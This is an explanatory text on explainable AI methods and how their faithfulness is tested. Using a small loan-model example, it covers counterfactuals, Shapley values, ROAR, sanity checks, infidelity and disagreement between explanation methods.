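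*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing the closest case that would have had a different outcome. In its example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing the model's internal logic.

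To find a counterfactual x′ for a case x, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for the input that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two cases. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Distance has to be defined, because there is no general way to say whether £5,000 of income is a bigger change than a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

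The choice of distance measure affects which counterfactual explanation is found. In one example, a small neural network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the goal was to find the closest inputs that would have produced an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance gave an answer with an impossible grade average of −1.6. With a weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

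For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome.

The weighted distance does not work for the loan model. If more than half of the applicants have the same value for a yes-or-no feature, its median absolute deviation is 0, and the formula would divide by zero. Counting changes is simpler. No single change is enough for the applicant with all three features, since clearing either missed payment leaves the score at 0.8 and clearing the debt leaves it at 0.6. Clearing both missed payments, A and B, lowers the score to 0.3, and the applicant is accepted. Clearing the debt and only one missed payment leaves the score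 at 0.6. The smallest counterfactual change is therefore to clear both A and B.

The applicant may not be able to make that change. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) calls a counterfactual feasible if it leaves fixed attributes alone, changes the others only in permitted directions and is consistent with cause and effect. It reserves "recourse" for a feasible counterfactual that is also close to the original case and changes few features. If both missed payments were recorded in error, the applicant can dispute them. If they are genuine and cannot be removed, no feasible counterfactual exists, because paying off the debt is not enough. The letter should then say that the applicant can do nothing for now.

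Barocas and colleagues describe other ways the advice can fail. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused because of it. The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant has finished following the advice. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. Without that promise, the lender should at least state in the letter how long the advice is likely to hold.

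### Two correct answers to one refusal

For the same applicant, the Shapley values are 0.25 for each missed payment and 0.2 for debt, so debt looks almost as important as either missed payment, yet the counterfactual does not mention debt at all. Both explanations are correct. The Shapley values divide up the rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.8, and debt contributes to that rise. Debt is missing from the counterfactual because it makes no difference to what would bring the score below 0.5.

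An applicant who received only the Shapley values could be misled by subtracting them from the score. By that calculation, correcting the first file and paying off the debt would lower the score by 0.25 + 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.35, which would be enough for the loan. The real score would be 0.6, and the lender would refuse again. An applicant who received the counterfactual would instead dispute both missed payments, or wait until both had disappeared from the files, and would not pay off the debt.

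The counterfactual could also mislead the applicant if the lender uses the score to set interest rates as well as to approve loans. Someone who clears both files but keeps the debt will score 0.3 and may pay more than someone who scores 0.1. Barocas and colleagues note that counterfactuals usually treat a loan as a yes-or-no outcome, which lets the lender decide what kind of loan the advice is for. A lender could choose the target that brings it the most profit.

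They also see a difference in purpose. Principal reasons tell people what counted against them, which they may deserve to know even if they can do nothing about it. Counterfactuals tell people how to get a better result, but can hide that a decision depended mostly on something they cannot change. A good refusal letter would therefore give both the reason and the change that would reverse the decision, and mention debt only as something that affects the score.

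### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution looks for the examples that led the model to behave as it does. The most direct measure of a training example's influence is the change in an output when a developer leaves that example out and trains again:

influence of z on x = f(x), trained on all the data − f(x), trained without z

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a model's prediction. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model once for every example, which takes far too much computation for a large model. Koh and Liang adapted the method from statistics in 2017. It uses gradients and the curvature of the training error to rank training examples by their estimated influence on one prediction. A developer can check the top-ranked examples for wrong labels or duplicated records.

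Redundancy causes the same problem here as in the loan model. If the training data contain two copies of a misleading record, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both appear harmless. Training is also partly random, so two models trained on identical data can give different outputs, which makes small influences hard to distinguish from noise. The shortcut is least reliable for large neural networks, whose training error has a much more complicated shape than the statistical theory assumes.

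A few unusual examples can also dominate the rankings, as they did for the insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews. Data attribution has less recent research behind it than other families of explanation methods, since only 2% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed were about it.

### Asking about concepts

Concept-based methods try to describe a model in terms that people use, such as the shape of a lesion for a radiologist, rather than in individual pixels. In one such method, TCAV, a person collects a set of pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. The model turns each picture into a list of internal numbers, and TCAV finds the direction in those numbers that best separates the two sets.

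TCAV then takes photographs of, for example, zebras and calculates whether shifting the model's activations slightly in the "stripes" direction would raise its output for "zebra". The result is the share of photographs for which the output would rise. A high share suggests that the model is generally sensitive to stripes when it recognises zebras, so this is a global explanation.

The result depends heavily on which examples a person picks. If all the striped pictures also show grass, the direction may represent grass as well. The method also cannot find a concept that nobody thought to test. Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, which researchers use mainly on language models, find directions without hand-picked examples, and people then name what each direction represents.

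Concept-based methods were the most common topic in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review, at 31% of papers, but they complain that the field has no precise definition of a concept. This makes a claim such as "the model uses the concept of malignancy" hard to disprove, so an engineer should ask for the example pictures before relying on it.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin would avoid all of these post-hoc methods in high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs well enough. Designers make a model interpretable by limiting its form, for example by allowing only a few features, requiring the output to rise whenever a certain feature rises, or building the model from a short list of if-then rules.

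She mainly disputes the belief that such limits make a model less accurate. For structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid supports the stronger claim that readable models can lead to higher accuracy. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved accuracy much more.

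COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It relies on more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. If people make mistakes in 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, and a judge who cannot see the calculation is unlikely to notice.

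Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Even an explanation that matches almost all of the model's outputs may use different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could help predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. The conditional Shapley value for an unused credit file has the same problem. Rudin's reply shows that ProPublica's model was poor evidence about how COMPAS works, but not that COMPAS treats people fairly.

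The argument that explanations must be wrong is convincing for surrogate models, which are meant to imitate the original model, but it is weaker for narrower statements. "Clearing both files would lead to acceptance" is exactly true of the loan model, although it could not replace the model. Because such a statement leaves things out, readers may draw wrong conclusions about the rest of the model's behavior.

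Interpretable models also have limits. A company that sells predictions may lose its income if customers can copy its three-rule model, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this. And even though the loan formula is completely readable, the lender still has to decide which reasons to put in the letter to the applicant.

The most important reply to Rudin is that many modern models have no known interpretable design, which she later accepted in a paper she co-wrote with Moshkovitz and colleagues. This narrows her earlier position more than it contradicts it. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. In 2018 she wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she acknowledged that one could exist.

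Her argument applies to data like the lender's three features. The lender should build the most accurate interpretable model it can, compare it with any black box on the same past loans, and accept the black box only if its gain in accuracy justifies the extra work of explaining it. For a system that reads bank statements or letters as free text, the lender may find no interpretable alternative. It would then have to show that a post-hoc explanation is faithful enough for the decision, or keep the system out of the decision.

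## How is an explanation tested against the model?

Engineers test an explanation by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result is what they would expect if the explanation were faithful. In a review, Dembinsky and colleagues counted more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite this count in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* as a sign that the field has not agreed on how to judge explanations.

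### Keeping the rationale, or removing it

A rationale is an explanation that picks out part of the input, such as two sentences of a film review, as the basis for an output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two tests for rationales. Let s(x) be the model's output for the whole input x, s(R) its output for the rationale R alone, and s(x ∖ R) its output for the input with R removed.

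sufficiency = s(x) − s(R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x ∖ R)

A low sufficiency value is better, despite the name, because the rationale alone then nearly reproduces the output. A high comprehensiveness value is better because the output then falls without the rationale. For the loan applicant with all three features and a score of 0.8, removing a feature means setting its value to 0.

| Rationale | Score with only this | Sufficiency | Score without this | Comprehensiveness |
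|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} or {B} | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| {A, C} or {B, C} | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The missed payment {A} does better than the debt {C} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, because the two credit files are redundant. Keeping only A preserves the whole effect of missed payments, but removing only A changes nothing because B is still there. Debt has no duplicate, so removing it always lowers the score by 0.2.

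Among rationales with two features, the best one still depends on the test, with {A, C} best on sufficiency and {A, B} best on comprehensiveness. A rationale that contains the whole input gets the best value on both tests, so comparisons are only fair between rationales of the same size.

It helps to test the explanation against the decision instead of the score. If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, {A, B} has the ideal sufficiency of 0 and the ideal comprehensiveness of 1, and no smaller rationale achieves both. Debt then contributes nothing to either measure. A lender that has to explain refusals should therefore test its explanations on refusals.

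Many methods give every word a number instead of selecting a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the rationale in turn and average the results. They also score randomly ranked words for comparison, because the values depend on the model as well as the explanation.

Their results include a clear case of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. In a task about the findings of medical trials, attention weights matched the passages people had marked as evidence far better than any other method did, scoring 0.506 against 0.014 for a random ranking. But their comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than the random ranking's −0.001. That model was poor at its task, which tends to make all the differences between methods small. On a fact-checking dataset where the model did well, LIME scored 0.212 on comprehensiveness, compared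 with 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random words.

### Removing features one after another

A deletion curve shows what happens as an engineer removes more and more of the input, starting with the features that the explanation ranks highest. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives the score as the area under this curve:

deletion = ∫₀¹ p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the model's probability for the original label after the engineer removes a fraction θ of the input. A smaller area under this curve is better, since removing important features should make the probability drop early. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better.

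The loan model has only three features, so each curve has four points. The areas below come from joining them with straight lines.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C, A, B | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.52 |
| A, C, B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.62 |

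The Shapley values from the all-zero baseline rank both missed payments above debt, as in the first row. This ranking does best on deletion because the second step removes the remaining missed payment and the score drops sharply. The ranking A, C, B is the worst on deletion but the best on insertion, because adding B right after A does not raise the score. Redundancy therefore makes the two curves disagree, much as it did with sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

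The result also depends on how the engineer blanks out a feature. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) points out that blurring part of an image and covering it with a constant colour can give different curves for the same explanation.

### Inputs the model has never seen

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out, or a review with every third word missing, is unlike anything in most training data. When the model's confidence drops on such an input, the cause may be this mismatch rather than the loss of evidence.

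Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way were 63.53% accurate. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, but the original classifier could not use it.

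Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe the problem differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the features is undoubtedly what lowered the confidence. But the model never learned how to respond to the reduced input, so its response, and therefore the explanation's score, depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started. People who read an importance score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

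As another example, suppose the two credit files in the loan model agreed for every past borrower. Training could then have produced any of these three terms for missed payments, because each person in the data gets the same score from all three.

| Term for missed payments | Score after removing A | Comprehensiveness of {A} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5·max(A, B) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.25·A + 0.25·B | 0.55 | 0.25 |
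| 0.5·A | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each value is correct for its own formula. But the test relies on an applicant whose files contain conflicting information, and the model was trained on no past loans to such applicants.

Hase and colleagues propose training models on reduced inputs as well as complete ones. For every training text, they added a copy with most of its words randomly removed and the label unchanged. The resulting models were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on reduced texts and only 0.7 points less accurate on complete ones, averaged over six datasets.

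Explanations of these models often scored worse. With one method, comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points. The ordinary models scored higher partly because a strange input could easily push their confidence to an extreme, so their higher scores are not a good reason to prefer them.

An engineer who cannot retrain a model can still choose how to remove words from its input. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of doing this on ordinary language models. Replacing words with a special mask symbol, or hiding them from the model's attention, reduced accuracy the least. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower when the model's predictions were averaged over plausible replacement words, although that method sounds more realistic.

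Another option, described in *F-Fidelity* (2024), is to remove only a limited, randomly chosen part of the highlighted features, which keeps the altered input closer to the training data. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be misleading for texts from a different field than the training data, and recommends comparing each explanation with a random one.

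Unfamiliar inputs also make it possible to cheat. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an added component that detects cut-down texts so that the system can respond to them differently. On the medical-trial task, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's performance on complete texts. A supplier could therefore report excellent scores for worthless explanations, and an auditor who only repeated the test would get the same scores.

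### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The engineer first explains the model's output for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked fraction t of each image's pixels with an average colour. Next, the engineer trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

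ROAR(t) = test accuracy of a model retrained without the top fraction t of each input

Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the explanation had found the pixels that carried the information.

One experiment compared removing features with and without retraining the model, using artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

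On photographs, three popular methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that ignores negative signals. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of 15 noisy copies of an image, did much better than random. The experiments required a lot of computation, with five models trained on each of 540 altered datasets.

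Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in ROAR. The retrained model is not the model the engineer wanted to explain, and it can use redundant features that the original ignored. If the lender's two credit files always agreed, a model retrained without the first file would predict just as well from the second. A correct explanation that the original model relied on the first file would then appear wrong. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend removing several different fractions of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last duplicate is gone.

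Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that blurring heatmaps before the test usually improved their ROAR results, even though blurring uses no information about the model and so cannot make a heatmap more informative about how the model works. The average result improved in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of blur, and in 76 or 78 with ROAD, a later variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's faults.

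The reason seems to be the shape of the region the engineer removes. Models retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed were 71% accurate. When the removed half was a single randomly placed rectangle, they were only 28% accurate. A model can make up for scattered missing pixels by using their neighbours, but it can't recover a bird that lay entirely inside the rectangle. Blurring a heatmap makes the removed region more like the rectangle.

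This also casts some doubt on the original winners, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, so part of the methods' lead may have come from removing compact regions. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR, but they advise reporting how blurry each method's heatmaps are alongside its score.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. After each step, they compared a new heatmap for the same image with the original.

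randomisation score = similarity( e(x), e′(x) )

e(x) is the explanation from the trained model, and e′(x) is the one from the randomised model. Their similarity, which should be low, can be the correlation between their pixel rankings or a measure of how alike they look as images.

The lender's debt letter would fail this kind of test. If an engineer swapped the two weights, debt would add 0.5 to the score and missed payments would add 0.2. The applicant would still score 0.8, but debt would now be the reason for the refusal. The letter would stay the same, because the component that writes it does so without inspecting the model. The Shapley values would change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5.

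Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while the heatmaps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model. People find such outlines convincing because they follow the object in the picture. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had become random, although the positive and negative signs were scrambled.

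A second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used a new network trained to memorise training images with shuffled labels. That network could not have learned what a handwritten 0 looks like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An engineer seeing that heatmap could easily have concluded that the network was working properly.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation, for example, passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

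*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the randomisation test to rank methods. The test favours noisy methods, because two noisy heatmaps have little in common and random noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers never respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful explanation should ignore the lake both before and after randomisation. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly better than plain gradients on a test that covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output.

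The test is still useful for detecting bad explanations, because an explanation that doesn't change at all when every weight is randomized cannot help anyone debug the model. A partial change is harder to interpret, and a complete change is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Small changes to the input

Two almost identical inputs should usually get almost identical explanations. Engineers call this property stability, and a common way to measure its absence is to look for the nearby input that changes the explanation most:

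instability = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The top of the fraction is the distance between the two explanations, and the bottom is the distance between the two inputs. Stefanowski also lists a simpler requirement, called identity, that the same input should always get the same explanation. LIME and sampled Shapley values can fail even this because they sample randomly, so an applicant who asked twice could get two different lists of reasons.

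Stability is easy to achieve without faithfulness, since a component that gave debt as the reason in every letter would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change abruptly. For example, an applicant with a missed payment on the first file only, and high debt, also scores 0.8, but clearing one file is now enough to get the loan, and the Shapley values are 0.5, 0 and 0.2. The explanation changes a lot because the model behaves differently for this applicant. An engineer who finds an unstable explanation should check whether the model's behaviour changes near that input before concluding that the method is at fault. Unlike stability, a related measure called infidelity compares the explanation with the model's behaviour, by checking whether the explanation predicts how the output responds to changes in the input.

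### Models whose correct explanation is known

All of these tests are indirect. Researchers who build the data themselves can know in advance what a correct explanation would contain and compare each method's explanation with it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this with nine explanation methods in September 2026.

They started from FunnyBirds, an earlier set of computer-generated bird pictures in which each species is a particular combination of parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The designers can delete the wings and fill in exactly the background that was behind them. They also include birds with missing parts in the training data, so an incomplete bird is not an unfamiliar input. The correct importance gⱼ of part j is the change in the model's output when it disappears:

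gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The definition concerns what the model relies on, so even an inaccurate model can have a known correct explanation.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then turned each silhouette's outline into a time series by measuring the distance from its centre to successive points along the edge. For tabular data, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of one hundredth, and defined a feature's importance as the change in output when it falls by one step. They measured agreement by adding up the overlap between the correct importances g and the explanation e:

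similarity = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

A perfect match scores 1. The table gives the average score for each method. RISE masks random parts of the input, DeepLIFT is related to gradient methods, LORE derives rules, and T-SHAP adapts Shapley values to time series.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
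| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, two versions | not tested | 0.386 and 0.424 | not tested |

No method did well on all the data it was tried on. KernelSHAP scored near zero on time series, probably because it treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature. The ranking also depended on the measure. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but came first, at 0.932, on a measure of whether a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. The gradient methods scored close to 0.5, which is what a random heatmap would get. LIME had an advantage because it first divided the picture into regions, so it gave little importance to the background.

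The plain gradient's high score of 0.980 on tabular data was nearly guaranteed by how the study defined importance. The study defined a feature's importance as the effect of changing that feature by one hundredth, which is almost what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP instead compared each case with a baseline of zero, so their lower scores do not show that they made that comparison badly.

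The same definition has a more serious weakness when features are redundant. For the refused loan applicant, removing one feature at a time gives "correct" importances of 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C. An explanation that named only debt would get a perfect similarity of 1, while the Shapley values, scaled to add up to 1, would get 0.29. The experiment would thus rate the misleading debt letter as correct. A benchmark for data with duplicated features would also need to remove combinations of features.

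Such benchmarks are most useful for finding methods that fail even in simple conditions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present theirs as a complement to tests on real applications, because synthetic data may be less complex than the data a deployed model handles.

### When the data change over time

An explanation that passes its tests today may be wrong next year, because the data a system receives can change over time (data drift) and developers often retrain models to keep up. In the August 2026 paper that also reports the animal-photograph survey, Stefanowski warns that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data. In a changing system, their explanations can become outdated, inconsistent with one another or misleading.

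Retraining can make last year's advice to an applicant wrong, but an explanation can also change while the model stays the same. When the loan model's baseline was the average of all eight possible applicants, half of whom have high debt, the Shapley value for debt was 0.1. If the share of applicants with high debt rose to 80% and the lender updated the baseline to match, the value would fall to 0.04, even though the applicant, the score and the refusal would be the same.

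The meaning of a feature can also change. If a credit bureau started to record late phone bills as missed payments, the explanation "any missed payment leads to refusal" would still be faithful to the model, but it would no longer describe the kind of borrower the lender meant to refuse. None of the tests above would detect this, because they only compare the explanation with the model.

When a model changes, one common response is to explain it again at regular intervals, but these snapshots do not show what caused the change. Stefanowski and colleagues have tried tracking explanations over time. In one study, they grouped similar cases, found a shared counterfactual change for each group, and tracked how its direction shifted. A large shift suggested that the model's decision boundary had moved and showed which features were most affected. In another study, they measured how far prototypes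 (typical examples that represent a model's predictions) moved.

According to Stefanowski, existing evaluation measures still describe explanations at single points in time, and evaluating explanations that change remains one of the hardest problems in the field. Until better measures exist, the lender can rerun its tests on a fixed set of applicants after every retraining. It should also run them on a sample of recent applicants, since the fixed set will gradually stop resembling the people who apply.

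## What should an engineer do when the tests disagree?

Faithfulness tests run on the same explanations often disagree about which one is best. Sometimes this is because a test is poor, but results can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake, as a short calculation on the loan model shows.

### One formula, two verdicts

People can read a feature attribution as a set of predictions. If debt has a share of 0.2, removing the debt should lower the score by 0.2. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the mean squared gap between the change that an attribution predicts and the change that an engineer observes:

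infidelity = mean over I of ( φ · I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

Here φ is the attribution and I is the change to the input. The predicted change in the output, φ · I, is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature. An infidelity of 0 means that every prediction was exact.

For the refused applicant with all three features, the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.2). Removing one feature at a time and recording how far the score falls gives (0, 0, 0.2) instead.

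| Features removed | Observed fall | Predicted by (0.25, 0.25, 0.2) | Squared gap | Predicted by (0, 0, 0.2) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

An engineer who removes one feature at a time averages the rows for A, B and C. The Shapley values then have an infidelity of about 0.042, which is worse than the 0 for (0, 0, 0.2). An engineer who removes all three features together uses only the last row, where the Shapley values score 0 and (0, 0, 0.2) scores 0.25. Both tests use the same formula, model and applicant, and every number is calculated exactly, so more careful measurement could not resolve the disagreement.

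Removing everything at once is also a weak test. The attribution (0, 0, 0.7), which assigns the whole score to the debt, also gets a perfect 0, because the test only requires the shares to add up to 0.7.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the choice of changes to the input determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. If the test removes one feature at a time, the best attribution records the effect of each removal. If the changes are tiny, the best attribution is the gradient, and if the test removes groups of features weighted as in KernelSHAP, the best attribution is the Shapley values. A supplier's claim that its method has the lowest infidelity therefore means little unless the supplier also reports which changes it tested.

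### When explanations conflict

Practitioners run into a similar problem when they use more than one explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output.

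The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

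In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation is faithful. The paper also reports that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules or had no way to resolve disagreements at work, but this figure comes from only 14 people: seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used a faithfulness metric.

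In many of these conflicts, both results can be correct. Sarpong and Commey point out that a plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then comparing how each method treats absent features. An engineer can learn much about the explanations from a disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

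Recent work has found disagreement even when the method stays the same. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, examines how a method's settings change its attributions. It treats strong disagreement as a warning sign, but notes that explanations in close agreement can all be wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models and finds that models with matching predictions can have different attributions. This is not necessarily an error in SHAP, since two models can compute the same outputs in different ways.

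*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to differences in how methods treat features that interact and features that are correlated. It divides the data into regions where these effects are small, so that the methods agree. In the loan model, an engineer could separate applicants by whether the second credit file shows a missed payment. Among those with a missed payment in that file, the first file never affects the score, and all methods would agree that only debt does. But the methods would be comparing refused applicants only with one another, so their agreement cannot explain why the lender refused them.

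### What attributions cannot reveal

Some limits apply however well an engineer computes an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

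The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. For any rule that answers such a question from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. Random guessing achieves the same trade-off between the two.

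Suppose a credit model uses only income, and its approval score is 0.2 at zero income and 0.7 at the applicant's income. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, 0.5. This holds whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with more features, one can build a model with any combination of attribution value and local behaviour by adjusting its output far from the case being explained.

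The theorem assumes inputs that can take many values and a flexible type of model, such as a neural network, so it does not cover the loan formula. It is also a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. To check this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

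These questions were local, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare a case with a baseline that may be far away, so the results were poor partly because the methods didn't suit the questions. People do make this mistake in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. That inference fails for the refused loan applicant. When the baseline is an applicant with a missed payment on the first file only, both missed payments have a Shapley value of 0, yet clearing both lowers the score by 0.5.

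One recommendation is to state the question exactly and then run the model enough times to answer it. For example, an engineer may want to know whether changing ten features by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical only for narrow questions.

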